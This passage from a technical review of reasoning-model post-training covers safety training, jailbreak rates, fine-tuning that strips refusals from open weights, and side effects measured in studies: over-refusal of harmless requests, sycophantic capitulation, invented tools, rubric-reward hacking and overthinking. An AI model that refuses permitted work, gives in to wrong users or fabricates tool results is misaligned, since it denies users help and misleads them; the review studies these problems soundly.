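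Accuracy fell as the amount of safety data increased, from 56.6% with 100 original DirectRefusal examples to 16.4% with 600. (In another series, accuracy was 29.0% in what looks like the same 600-example condition, so individual runs may vary a lot.) Ten examples were enough to restore refusals, raising the average share of safe responses from 38.3% to between 88% and 98%, depending on the dataset. Xie and colleagues conclude that safety training mostly reactivates something the model already knows.

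Training on ten examples did not teach the model when to refuse. After ten examples from STAR-1, it answered only 30.2% of the harmless questions in XSTest. After ten from R1-ACT, all of them harmful requests, it answered 43.8%. After the full R1-ACT set, which also includes harmless requests, it answered 81.2%. Developers need to train a model on both harmful and harmless requests if they want it to distinguish between them.

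### Reasoning about a safety policy

SafeChain, STAR-1 and RealSafe-R1 all use SFT to teach a model to think about a request before deciding whether to answer it. SafeChain has about 40,000 examples distilled from a reasoning model. RealSafe-R1 also distills its examples and filters them for quality. STAR-1 has only 1,000, and each trace applies usage policies that leading AI companies have published. Sun and colleagues compared all three with R1-ACT on the 7-billion-parameter R1-distilled model:

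| Training | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.7 | 4.7 |
| SafeChain | 59.3 | 2.0 |
| R1-ACT | 78.8 | 49.0 |
| STAR-1 | 94.3 | 35.0 |
| RealSafe-R1 | 97.1 | 64.7 |

Although these figures come from researchers promoting a rival method, SafeChain's weak effect matches what Huang and colleagues found. STAR-1 offers the best compromise in the table, but a model that refuses a third of harmless requests would frustrate its users, even if those requests were chosen because they sound dangerous.

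Training on STAR-1 lowered this model's reasoning accuracy by 4.0 points, from 65.5 to 61.5. In Xie and colleagues' tests, it lowered s1.1-7B's accuracy by 17.1 points. The two studies used different reasoning tests, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is another sign that how much a safety dataset reduces reasoning accuracy depends on the model.

Yong and Bach mixed STAR-1 examples into the 1,000 reasoning examples behind s1.1-7B and repeated the training from the original Qwen assistant, rather than adding a separate safety stage. Fifty safety examples were enough to bring refusals above 95% on their safety benchmarks, with no loss on GPQA-Diamond or MATH-500. About 37% of the new model's safe responses still contained an excuse for complying, but the model refused anyway. The main results don't cover over-refusal, which is a serious gap given how much ten STAR-1 examples worsened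 it in the other study.

Mixing safety examples into the reasoning data is probably the first thing to try for a developer who controls that data, because it adds little to the cost of training and the model keeps practising long reasoning throughout. This may not be an option for a developer who starts from somebody else's finished reasoning model.

### Preference training with separate weights

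DPO normally treats the reasoning and the answer as one text. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (Hu, Datla and colleagues, 2026) found that about 15% of their model's unsafe responses combined sound reasoning with an unsafe answer, or the reverse. The method therefore gives the two parts separate losses.

The model first goes through SFT on general and safety examples with written reasoning. It then writes several responses to each harmful prompt, and a judge scores the harmfulness of the reasoning, the answer and the whole. For each pair of responses, let $d_r$ be the difference in harmfulness between the two reasoning traces and $d_a$ the difference between the two answers. The loss is

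$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{d_r}{d_r + d_a}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reasoning}} + \frac{d_a}{d_r + d_a}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}}.$$

If the traces differ by 3 points and the answers by 1, the reasoning gets a weight of 0.75. If the better response overall has the worse reasoning, the differences have opposite signs and one weight becomes negative. Training then favors the reasoning from the response that scored lower overall. This is sensible, but the loss doesn't limit how far training can push in that direction.

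On average over 20 kinds of jailbreak, the success rate against Llama-3.1-8B was 5.4% after SFT, 1.0% after ordinary DPO and 0.8% after weighted DPO, so most of the improvement came from ordinary DPO. For Llama-2-7B, the rates were 7.6%, 9.1% and 3.4%.

Hu and colleagues also say that the weighting protects general ability. They cite Mistral-7B, which scored 48.3 on the MMLU knowledge test after one kind of safety SFT, 41.5 after ordinary DPO and 54.7 after weighted DPO. The 41.5 may be a copying error, because it and its standard deviation exactly match the Llama-2 result. On the other two models, the scores after ordinary and weighted DPO differed by about two points or less.

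The experiments show that the method can make a model resist jailbreaks, but not that it avoids the safety tax in a model already trained to reason. This is because they started mainly from base Llama and Mistral models and used MMLU, which tests knowledge more than long reasoning. The main results also leave out over-refusal. When Hu and colleagues started from the assistant version of Llama-3.1-8B, an older method called STAIR did better than theirs after three rounds of training, with a lower jailbreak rate (1.3% against 2.9%) and a higher MMLU score (71.3 against 65.3).

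### Reinforcement learning with several safety rewards

Sun and colleagues' own method, SAVeR², dates from November 2026 and combines several of these ideas:

1. **Warm-up.** The model goes through SFT on responses to 100 harmful prompts. A stronger model writes the responses, which assess the request, explain why it is harmful, refuse, and suggest something safe instead.
2. **Selection.** The warmed-up model answers each candidate prompt several times. Its average reward shows how hard the prompt is. The method discards the easy prompts and mostly keeps those near a target difficulty that depends on the size of the model.
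3. **Reinforcement learning.** GRPO trains the model on safety and reasoning prompts together. A response to a harmful prompt earns the sum of four rewards: for assessing safety in the reasoning, for keeping both texts free of harmful content, for an answer that agrees with the reasoning, and for useful advice.
4. **Projection.** When the safety update would undo reasoning skill, the method removes the part that conflicts.

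The last step works on gradients, the directions in which training moves the parameters. Let $g_s$ be the gradient of the safety loss and $g_r$ the gradient of the reasoning loss. If they point in broadly opposite directions, their inner product $\langle g_s, g_r\rangle$ is negative, and the method replaces $g_s$ with

$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0, \langle g_s, g_r\rangle)}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r.$$

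Suppose there are only two parameters, with $g_r = (1, 0)$ and $g_s = (-1, 1)$. The inner product is −1, so the corrected safety gradient is $(-1, 1) + (1, 0) = (0, 1)$. The update still improves safety through the second parameter but no longer works against reasoning through the first. Sun and colleagues prove that the remaining harm to reasoning depends on the squares of the step sizes, so it stays small if the steps are small. The proof covers only the reasoning objective used in training.

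The paper calls its safety rewards verifiable, but GPT-4o assigns the scores, following guidelines that another model writes for each prompt. This makes the rewards closer to a rubric than to a mathematics checker, so they could be open to the same kinds of reward hacking as rubric-based rewards.

On the 7-billion-parameter R1-distilled model, SAVeR² handled 99.0% of harmful requests safely and lowered average reasoning accuracy only slightly, from 65.5 to 64.8. The loss was larger on LiveCodeBench, where the score fell from 39.8 to 33.7. The reinforcement learning also included mathematics and code, which may have offset some of the loss in reasoning. Removing the projection, the most distinctive part of the method, lowered the MATH-500 score from 93.1 to 90.6 and the LiveCodeBench score from 33.7 to 32.5, so its benefit was modest.

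The safety scores show that these headline results come from a version trained without harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. That version refused 47.7% of harmless requests. A second version, trained with such prompts, refused 22.3% of harmless requests and handled 96.1% of harmful ones safely, a better balance than any of the four datasets achieved. But the paper's main reasoning results are for the first version, so they do not show that one model combines high safety, low over-refusal and intact reasoning.

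SAVeR² also worked on the full 671-billion-parameter R1, whose training had already included a harmlessness reward. The share of reasoning traces that passed BSA rose from 38.0% to 73.0%, and the share of safe answers rose from 94.6% to 98.8%. R1's MMLU score fell by 1.3 points.

### The same dataset in different hands

STAR-1 appears in several studies, which makes it possible to see how much the results depend on the model and the tests. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, provide the most independent evidence, because they were not promoting a training method of their own. These are the percentages before and after training on STAR-1:

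| Study | Model | Harmful requests: unsafe or compliant responses | Harmless requests refused | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | 61.7 → 1.6 | 0.0 → 50.8 | 57.8 → 40.7 |
| Sun and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 48.3 → 5.7 | 4.7 → 35.0 | 65.5 → 61.5 |
| Ri and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 86.9 → 41.0 | 6.0 → 45.5 | – |
| Ri and colleagues | Olmo 3 7B Think | 70.6 → 39.2 | 21.2 → 49.8 | – |
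| Ri and colleagues | Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3 → 35.8 | 38.5 → 45.3 | – |
| Ri and colleagues | GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5 → 71.7 | 44.9 → 14.8 | – |

The changes within a row are meaningful, but the levels are not comparable between studies. Ri and colleagues chose difficult prompts because current models do too well on the standard sets for those sets to reveal differences. They counted compliance and refusal with four classifiers, while the other two studies mainly used a single classifier to judge whether the response was safe. The reasoning averages also come from different tests.

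OpenAI had already trained GPT-OSS-20B to refuse harmful requests, but after training on 1,000 outside examples, the model complied with nearly three times as many. The new traces apparently overwrote better refusal behavior, so a developer should measure a model's existing refusals before adding a general-purpose safety dataset.

Ri and colleagues tested five other training methods, including R1-ACT and STAIR. None of the six improved both measures on any of the four models. Some trade-offs may still be worthwhile. For example, a preference method called RAPO cut Qwen3-8B's compliance with harmful requests by 52 points but raised over-refusal by 29 points. On Phi-4-Reasoning, the same method made both measures worse. The comparison does not include weighted DPO or SAVeR².

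### Whether reasoning about a request makes a model safer

Ri and colleagues found little sign that time to think helped the four models they tested make better decisions about what to refuse. A simple classifier could usually predict whether a model would refuse from its internal state at the first token of reasoning. Given a random refusal and a random compliant response, the classifier ranked the two correctly 84 to 95% of the time. The word the model wrote at that point was a much weaker predictor.

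They also cut reasoning traces off at different points and sampled eight answers from each point. They measured disagreement among the answers as $4q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share that are refusals. This is 1 when the answers split evenly and 0 when they all agree. Its average was below 0.2 after a fifth of the reasoning. Later passages sometimes switched between arguments for helping and for refusing, but 71 to 92% of these switches had no significant effect on the answer.

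Turning thinking off left the usual decision to refuse or comply unchanged on 70 to 97% of prompts. Where thinking changed that decision, it made GPT-OSS-20B more likely to refuse and the other three models more likely to comply, on both harmful and harmless requests.

Other comparisons of Qwen3's two modes disagree. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) tested three model sizes on 2,000 difficult requests. Thinking raised the rate of harmful answers from 35.4% to 41.4% with 8 billion parameters, from 32.3% to 35.6% with 14 billion, and from 30.9% to 41.5% with 32 billion. *SafeRBench* (2025) reports that thinking made mid-sized Qwen3 models safer and only the smallest and largest more dangerous. The studies used different prompts and scoring, so neither result is conclusive for mid-sized models.

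The evidence for reasoning is stronger when it is part of the safety training. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the same base models on safety examples with and without written reasoning. Including the reasoning lowered the average jailbreak rate from 30.2% to 6.6% for Mistral-7B and from 9.2% to 5.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. When Sun and colleagues removed the reward for assessing safety in the reasoning, the share of jailbreaks handled safely fell from 98.4% to 89.6% on one test.

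These findings are compatible with those of Ri and colleagues. Training a model to explain its refusals might improve the judgement it makes before it starts to write, even if its visible reasoning does not determine whether it refuses. If so, developers should judge safety reasoning by whether the model also refuses new kinds of harmful request, not by how thoughtful the trace looks.

So far, the gains from safety training extend only partly to harmful goals that a model has to infer. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) describes tests that scatter the parts of a harmful goal through a long text. After STAR-1 training, the 7-billion-parameter R1-distilled model was safe every time the goal appeared in one place, but less reliable when it had to put the parts together. Its refusals of harmless XSTest questions also rose from 1.6% to 36.4%.

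### Removing refusals from downloaded weights

Everything so far assumes that nobody retrains the model to remove its refusals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. *TamperBench* (2026) reviews evidence that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can suppress refusals and that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken them. It is not surprising that a small amount of training can remove refusals, since ten examples can be enough to teach them.

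Fine-tuning can remove refusals from closed models too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that researchers have done this to GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. But a company that runs such a service can screen the training data, test the resulting model and withdraw access, whereas the developer of an open-weight model cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

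Researchers are trying to build safeguards that survive retraining. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes this work as promising but not yet robust. Methods meant to make a model unlearn dangerous knowledge have often only hidden it, and fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has brought it back.

Another approach is to leave dangerous material out of the original training data, so that there is less for fine-tuning to recover. This seemed more durable, but *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) challenges the main evidence for it. The paper reproduces much of the apparent resistance in an unfiltered model by changing the model's parameters without changing the function they compute. This suggests that the earlier tests measured how hard the model was to fine-tune rather than how much dangerous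 knowledge it lacked.

For now, developers deciding whether to release a model's weights have to assume that someone will remove its refusals. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes a fine-tuning study that Thinking Machines Lab ran before publishing its Inkling models in July 2026, to find out what the models could do in the worst case. The lab judged that they were unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. For more capable models, it proposes starting with monitored access and widening it only as evidence allows.

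Refusal training is still worth doing because most users never try to remove it. It protects them, and people who use products built on the model, from harmful answers they did not seek. Companies that build those products may more often weaken the refusals by accident than on purpose. Fine-tuning a downloaded model on mathematics or code can weaken them without the company noticing, so the company needs to repeat the safety and over-refusal tests on the version it deploys.

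## Side effects on helpfulness

Safety training can make a model refuse harmless requests, and other training stages also have side effects that users notice. A model may abandon a correct answer when the user objects, invent a tool it doesn't have, give nearly the same reply every time, ignore a formatting request, or reason at length about a trivial question. Researchers have used Olmo 3's published checkpoints to find out which stage causes two of these problems.

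### Giving in to a user who is wrong

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of the truth. Blank, Ying and colleagues (August 2026) measured one form of it in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They chose 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then challenged each correct answer with eleven objections, ranging from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." The sycophancy rate is the share of cases in which the model switched to a wrong answer.

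For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct, the rate was 12% after SFT, 32% after DPO and 33% after RL. Olmo 3 Think's DPO stage also paired responses from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, but Instruct models answer without a chain of thought, so these figures don't show what happened to Olmo 3 Think.

No example in the preference data explicitly taught this behavior. Only 4% of the pairs came from conversations with several turns, and the user corrected a fact in only 11 pairs. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a user's false belief, it was preferred only 10.6% of the time.

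The cause seems to be the difference between the two teachers. On the same test, Qwen3 32B gave in 13.6% of the time and Qwen3 0.6B 0.6% of the time. DPO amplifies whatever distinguishes the better responses from the worse ones, so Blank and colleagues used the teachers' rates, $s_C$ for the better response and $s_R$ for the worse, to calculate

$$\ln\frac{s_C}{s_R}.$$

This is about 3.1 for the two Qwen models. Across 15 runs with different teacher pairs, it accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' sycophancy. When the researchers reversed the labels on the Qwen pairs, so that the small model's response always counted as better, the student's sycophancy rate fell to 0.6%.

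Reversing the labels doesn't fix the problem, because it also lowered accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test from 58% with the original labels to 39%. Part of that drop came from long answers that the test cut off. The reversed model also still gave in 82% of the time when the user named a particular wrong answer. Olmo 3 Instruct gave in about 97% of the time in that case, both before and after DPO. The damage from DPO is therefore narrower than the headline figures suggest, because it appears only when the user objects without proposing an alternative.

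Filtering out up to 60,000 of the pairs that seemed most responsible had little effect, and 75,000 randomly chosen Qwen pairs were enough to produce a rate of 31%. Changing the teachers worked better. Training only on pairs that a GPT model had judged, with responses from a pool of 23 models, gave a rate of 21%. In Tülu 3, which used only judged pairs, DPO lowered the rate from 11% to 7%, but the rate rose to 27% when the researchers replaced the responses with Qwen pairs. Using only judged pairs may reduce ability somewhat, since Ettinger and colleagues got their best average score by combining both kinds of pairs.

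Written reasoning may offer some protection against sycophancy. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked six models questions with and without an opinion from the user or a Stanford professor. Asking for step-by-step reasoning usually made the models less likely to adopt the opinion. When Qwen2.5-7B had originally been right and the professor favored a wrong answer, it switched 84% of the time without reasoning and 21% of the time with it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate instead rose from 16% to 25% with reasoning. When reasoning made a model more sycophantic, the text often contained calculation errors, invented facts or one-sided arguments for the suggested answer. Five of the six models were ordinary assistants, so these results are more about prompting a model to reason than about training it to.

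### Inventing tools

An agent that lacks the right tool for a task should say so. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (October 2025) tested this with requests that together required 296 different tools. In the first part, the model had no tools. In the second, it had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The model failed if a language model judged that it had made up a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

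The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on tool-use tasks. One version had to reason before acting, and the other called tools directly. They then tried two remedies on the version that reasoned. The table gives failure rates in percent, along with the reward on ordinary tool-use tasks:

| Training | No tool available | Irrelevant tool only | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8 | 54.7 | 0.22 |
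| RL without reasoning | 41.4 | 63.6 | 0.28 |
| RL with reasoning | 90.2 | 100.0 | 0.45 |
| RL with reasoning, plus a warning in the prompt | 87.5 | 98.9 | 0.44 |
| RL with reasoning, then DPO | 55.8 | 71.4 | 0.34 |

Yin and colleagues attribute most of the increase to the reasoning step. But the version that reasoned also became much better at using tools, so it may just have learned more strongly that a tool call earns a reward. Comparing checkpoints with equal task rewards would help distinguish the two explanations.

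Other results point to reasoning training as a cause. GRPO on school mathematics, without tools, also raised both failure rates. The Qwen model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's traces failed 74.3% of the time when it had no tools, so SFT can cause the problem too. Turning on thinking in Qwen3-8B raised the failure rate from 36.2% to 56.8% when only an irrelevant tool was available. With no tools, the rate rose only from 4.1% to 5.4%, a difference of about four requests.

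Standard tests can miss this problem. After RL with reasoning, the model's IFEval score fell by only 2.6 points, and its score on a separate test of tool calling rose from 13.6 to 23.5. Developers therefore need to include requests that the model can't fulfill in their tests.

The DPO stage used preference pairs that favored admitting a tool was missing over inventing a result. To keep the model from becoming too cautious, it also used pairs that favored using an available tool over declining. DPO reversed about 62% of the increase in failures with no tools, but also almost half of the gain in task reward. The paper calls this trade-off unavoidable, though one DPO run can't establish that. The paper recommends training objectives that reward abstention as well as success, but doesn't test one.

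### Answers that become alike

Variety matters when someone wants ten ideas for a story, or when software samples many solutions and takes a vote. In April 2026, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced its loss through 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt in 15 tasks and removed any reasoning traces. They then converted each final answer into a vector $e_i$ that represents its meaning, and measured diversity as the average distance between pairs:

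$$D = \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big(1 - \cos(e_i, e_j)\big),$$

where $K$ is 16. If all the answers mean the same thing, $D$ is close to zero. These are the percentages of the base model's diversity that remained after each stage:

| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38 | 62 |
| DPO | 34 | 39 |
| Final RL | 38 | 34 |

Think lost most of its variety during SFT. Instruct's SFT started from the Think SFT checkpoint and restored some of what had been lost, but DPO then removed much of it. The RL-Zero models, which skipped SFT and DPO, kept 93% of their variety on average. They were much less accurate, scoring 50 to 61% on school mathematics compared with 93% for Think.

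Turning off Think's reasoning didn't bring the variety back. Variety rose slightly in creative writing and changed little or not at all elsewhere, while accuracy fell by 18 points on school mathematics and 32 on geometry. The loss of variety is therefore in the weights and does not come from reasoning before answering. The study compared only final answers, so the reasoning traces may be more varied.

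Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes, which are not worth keeping. To estimate how much, Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement using only correct responses. On IFEval, 83% of the drop remained, so most of it was a narrowing of correct answers. In mathematics, 57 to 64% of the drop remained, and on the HumanEval coding test, under 10% did.

This narrowing makes repeated sampling less useful. On algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and Think with its reasoning turned off both got about 49% right, but the RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the RL-Zero model's accuracy by 15 points and Think's by 7. In creative writing, a language-model judge chose the trained models' stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time, even though the stories had become much more alike.

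Karouzos and colleagues blame Think's early loss of variety on its two SFT teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and recommend using more teachers with different training. They didn't test this directly. Instruct was trained on broader data but still ended up with slightly less variety than Think, so more teachers may only delay the loss. They suggest that preserving variety to the end will probably require changing the training algorithm, for example by rewarding varied output.

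### Losing track of the instructions

Reasoning training can make a model worse at following instructions about the form of its answer, as RLHF did in Nemotron-Cascade. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) added checkable requirements, such as avoiding commas or answering in Chinese, to 420 mathematics problems. The best of 23 reasoning models met all of a problem's requirements in only 51% of its responses.

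To find the cause, they trained Qwen base models on mathematics in several ways. For Qwen2.5-7B, the results in percent were:

| Training | All requirements met | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 | 13.6 |
| SFT on reasoning traces | 7.9 | 23.1 |
| SFT, then RL | 7.6 | 32.8 |
| RL only | 10.5 | 28.4 |
| RL only, with a small reward for format | 14.5 | 24.8 |

SFT reduced helpfulness the most, and RL alone reduced it less. However, the base model had little ability to begin with, and the effect was smaller in other models. In the math-specialized version of Qwen2.5-7B, SFT reduced compliance by only seven problems out of 420.

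Models may miss instructions after long reasoning because the trace separates the instruction from the answer. Fu and colleagues tested this by repeating the requirements at the end of the reasoning. Qwen3-32B then met all of them in 59.3% of responses, up from 43.8%, but its accuracy fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B's accuracy fell from 51.9% to 30.0%.

Reasoning also changes which instructions a model breaks. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) ran IFEval on five Qwen3 models with thinking on and off. Thinking lowered overall scores by only 0.6 to 3.5 points, but it changed the result on 10 to 20% of prompts. It helped with requirements that need planning, such as counting or coordinating parts of a response, and hurt with exact details, such as a forbidden punctuation mark. Part of the harm came from longer final answers, which give the model more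 chances to break a requirement. Senthil Kumar grouped the requirements after seeing the Qwen3 results, which could have exaggerated the pattern, but it also appeared in all four models from Tencent's Hunyuan family. Thinking raised the overall scores of three of those four models and left the fourth unchanged.

Models are even worse at following instructions about their reasoning, such as which language to think in. *ReasonIF* (2025) found that even the best open model it tested complied in fewer than 25% of its reasoning traces.

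One remedy is to reason only when it helps, and *When Thinking Fails* (2025) proposes training a separate classifier to decide when to reason. Another is to transfer instruction-following ability from an ordinary assistant built on the same base model. In *RAIN-Merging*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) do this without further training by subtracting the base model's weights from the assistant's and adding the difference to the reasoning model. Simple addition can stop the model from marking where its reasoning ends, so they first remove the part of the difference that would affect those markers. They then give more weight to the remaining parts that direct attention to the user's instructions. They report better instruction following on four tests without a loss of reasoning quality.

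### Thinking too long about easy questions

*OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim et al., 2025) measured how much models think about questions as simple as converting one meter to centimeters. Qwen3-8B averaged 1,588 thinking tokens and got 98.1% right, compared with 95.9% with thinking turned off. Mistral's Magistral Small averaged 3,303 tokens, while GPT-OSS-120B averaged 154. Superficial features of a question can lengthen the thinking; each irrelevant multiple-choice option added about 42 tokens.

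Much of the extra length comes from SFT on long traces. Microsoft fine-tuned Phi-4 on such traces to make Phi-4-reasoning, then added a short RL stage to make Phi-4-reasoning-plus. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (Srivastava, Hussain et al., 2025) tested all three models on basic arithmetic and list operations. Phi-4 averaged 379 tokens with 78.9% accuracy, Phi-4-reasoning averaged 6,066 tokens with 72.2%, and Phi-4-reasoning-plus averaged 6,781 tokens with 69.5%.

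A more general test is to prompt the model for a trial answer at each step of its reasoning and record when the final answer first appears. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) tested five reasoning models this way and found that they produced 41 to 52% of their tokens after that point. Not all of these tokens are useless, because it is only clear afterward that the answer didn't change, and the same checking might catch a mistake on another problem. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (October 2026) used a different measure and put the surplus at 41 to 74% in six models. It was highest on MATH, at 79%, and lower on harder science questions, at 61%.

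A smaller model isn't necessarily cheaper to run. In *OckBench* (2025), Qwen3.5-9B averaged 116,200 tokens per problem and got 21.5% right, while a much larger model in the same family used 26,200 and got 67.5% right. However, small models gain more from thinking on simple tasks. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) found that thinking improved Qwen3's performance on simple mathematics mainly in models below about 4 to 8 billion parameters.

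Aggarwal and colleagues compared several ways to save tokens, and checked whether each one hurt performance on hard problems:

| Model and method | Thinking tokens, easy questions | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1,172 | 91.5 | 23.6 |
| with AdaptThink (RL with a length reward) | 211 | 90.8 | 25.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,588 | 98.1 | 47.7 |
| with L1 (RL with a length reward) | 867 | 97.5 | 34.6 |
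| merged with a model that writes less | 1,024 | 97.6 | 46.5 |
| Qwen3 models, average | 1,493 | 96.7 | 43.1 |
| told not to overthink | 1,147 | 96.7 | 42.0 |

Length rewards can leave gaps in the written reasoning, and the two in the table had very different effects on hard problems. Asking the model not to overthink cut token use by 23% with almost no downside, so it is an easy first step for someone who can't retrain the model.

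Developers can also shorten the training examples. *Ring-Zero* (2026) did this after the first RL stage made its trillion-parameter model's reasoning extremely long. It sampled several solutions to each problem, kept the shortest correct one, and had the model remove any passages it judged redundant. It then retrained the base model on the results before continuing with RL.

Reductions in thinking tokens on mathematics may not carry over to other questions. AdaptThink cut thinking tokens by 82% on the easy questions overall, but by only 37% on those outside mathematics.

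## Measuring whether the training worked

To attribute an improvement to a training stage, a developer has to compare two models that differ only in that stage and know how much their scores could differ by chance. Even a real difference in scores may not mean better reasoning, because shorter responses or cleaner answer formatting can also raise a score.

### Changing one thing at a time

Both models should start from the same checkpoint and train on the same prompts, unless the experiment is testing the choice of prompts. They should also use the same amount of training compute. If only one model gets an extra DPO stage, the gain could come from the additional training rather than from DPO, so the other model should continue the previous stage for the same amount of compute. The test prompts, sampling settings, token limit and answer checker should also be the same for both.

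We learn little about the effect of any one training stage by comparing two companies' finished models. In *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that systems with the same RL algorithm can differ in their prompts, teacher models and answer checkers, and any of these differences might explain why one system scores higher.

The right control for a data filter is a random sample of the same size. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned open models to reason in Greek. In one experiment, they kept the 15,607 traces that scored highest for features such as backtracking and checking. The resulting model scored 69.5, the same as a model trained on all 62,562 traces. A model trained on 15,607 random traces scored 69.0, so the filter did little better than random selection. Without that control, the filter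 would have seemed to have found the most useful quarter of the data.

### How much a score can move by chance

If a model answers each of AIME's 30 questions once and gets 60% right, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{30}} = 0.089,$$

or about 9 points. For two models tested separately, the gap would have to reach about 25 points to pass the usual 5% significance test.

Some of this error comes from the model, which may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. The rest comes from the choice of questions, since another 30 might have been easier. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two. Let $p_i$ be the model's chance of solving question $i$, $N$ the number of questions and $K$ the number of samples per question. The squared standard error is then

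$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\text{Var}(p_i) + \frac{\text{mean}\big(p_i(1-p_i)\big)}{K}\right].$$

Averaging more samples shrinks only the second term. Suppose the model has a 90% chance on half of the AIME questions and a 30% chance on the other half:

| Samples per question | Standard error, these 30 questions only | Standard error, including the choice of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 | 8.9 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
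| 32 | 1.3 | 5.6 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 5.5 |

With 32 samples per question, the developer knows quite precisely how the model does on these questions, but learns little more about how it would do on similar ones.

Comparing two checkpoints question by question makes smaller differences detectable, because a hard question is usually hard for both and much of the variation in difficulty cancels out. In Wang's example, a 164-question coding test with scores around 50%, the smallest detectable gap is 11 points with one run per checkpoint and no pairing. Pairing the questions and averaging many samples lowers it to between 2 and 4 points. Developers therefore need to keep the result for every question, not just the overall score.

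Suppose a model gains 3 points on AIME between two training stages, measured with 32 samples per question from each checkpoint. Sampling alone gives the difference a standard error of 1.8 points. If the true gain also varies between questions with a standard deviation of 10 points, the total standard error is about 2.5, and the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 8. This is weak evidence of any improvement, and the 1.9-point gain from Olmo 3 Think's last stage is weaker still. On 500 questions with the same variation, the standard error would be 0.6, and a 3-point gain would be convincing.

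### When the same recipe gives different models

A convincing gain shows that one checkpoint is better than another, which is enough to decide which to release. But to claim that one training method is better, a developer also has to know how much the results vary between runs of the same method with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one configuration three times and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That range is wider than every effect of data or recipe they had measured from single runs. They estimated the number of runs needed for each method as

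$$n \gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\Delta$ is the true difference. This gives a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. With their $\sigma$ of 4.4 points, detecting a 3.2-point difference would take about 40 runs of each method. Three runs are too few to pin down $\sigma$, whose 95% interval runs from 2.3 to 27.7, so the 40 is only a rough guide.

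Rewards are just as hard to compare. In August 2026, Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, trained Qwen3-8B to decide whether an assistant should speak up in a group conversation. One reward covered only correct decisions, and the other added a bonus when a correct decision depended on the written reasoning. They trained three models with each. To measure dependence, they compared how often the decision changed when neutral filler replaced the reasoning and when the model kept the first half of it. A larger gap between the two rates means that the content of the reasoning mattered more:

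| Reward | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions only | 4.6 | −7.0 | 11.0 |
| With the bonus for dependence | 8.0 | 11.0 | 6.3 |

The gap averaged 2.9 points without the bonus and 8.4 with it, a smaller difference than the spread among the three runs without it. A researcher who trained one model with each reward could have found a gap 18 points larger with the bonus or almost 5 points smaller. Testing more conversations would not have revealed the problem, since each of the six gaps was already statistically significant. The untrained model's gap was 12.6 points, larger than any of them. The experiment measured dependence on reasoning in one unusual task, so it doesn't show that accuracy varies as much.

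In other work the variation is much smaller. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) repeated RL on programming problems three times and reported a standard deviation of at most 0.5 points for a 32-billion-parameter model and about 0.7 to 1.0 for a 7-billion-parameter one. With a standard deviation of 1 point, the formula above gives about three runs per method instead of 40. *SD-Search* (2026) trained with five seeds and reported standard deviations of 0.6 to 1.0 points on tests with thousands of questions, but 2.2 to 2.8 points on a test with 125.

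Kirouane and Petrocheilos advise retraining the baseline with a new seed before trying any variations, because nobody can look up how much results will differ between seeds in a new setup. Some measures are steadier than accuracy. In their three runs, the typical trace stayed between 132 and 152 words and the reasoning was always in Greek.

### One try or many

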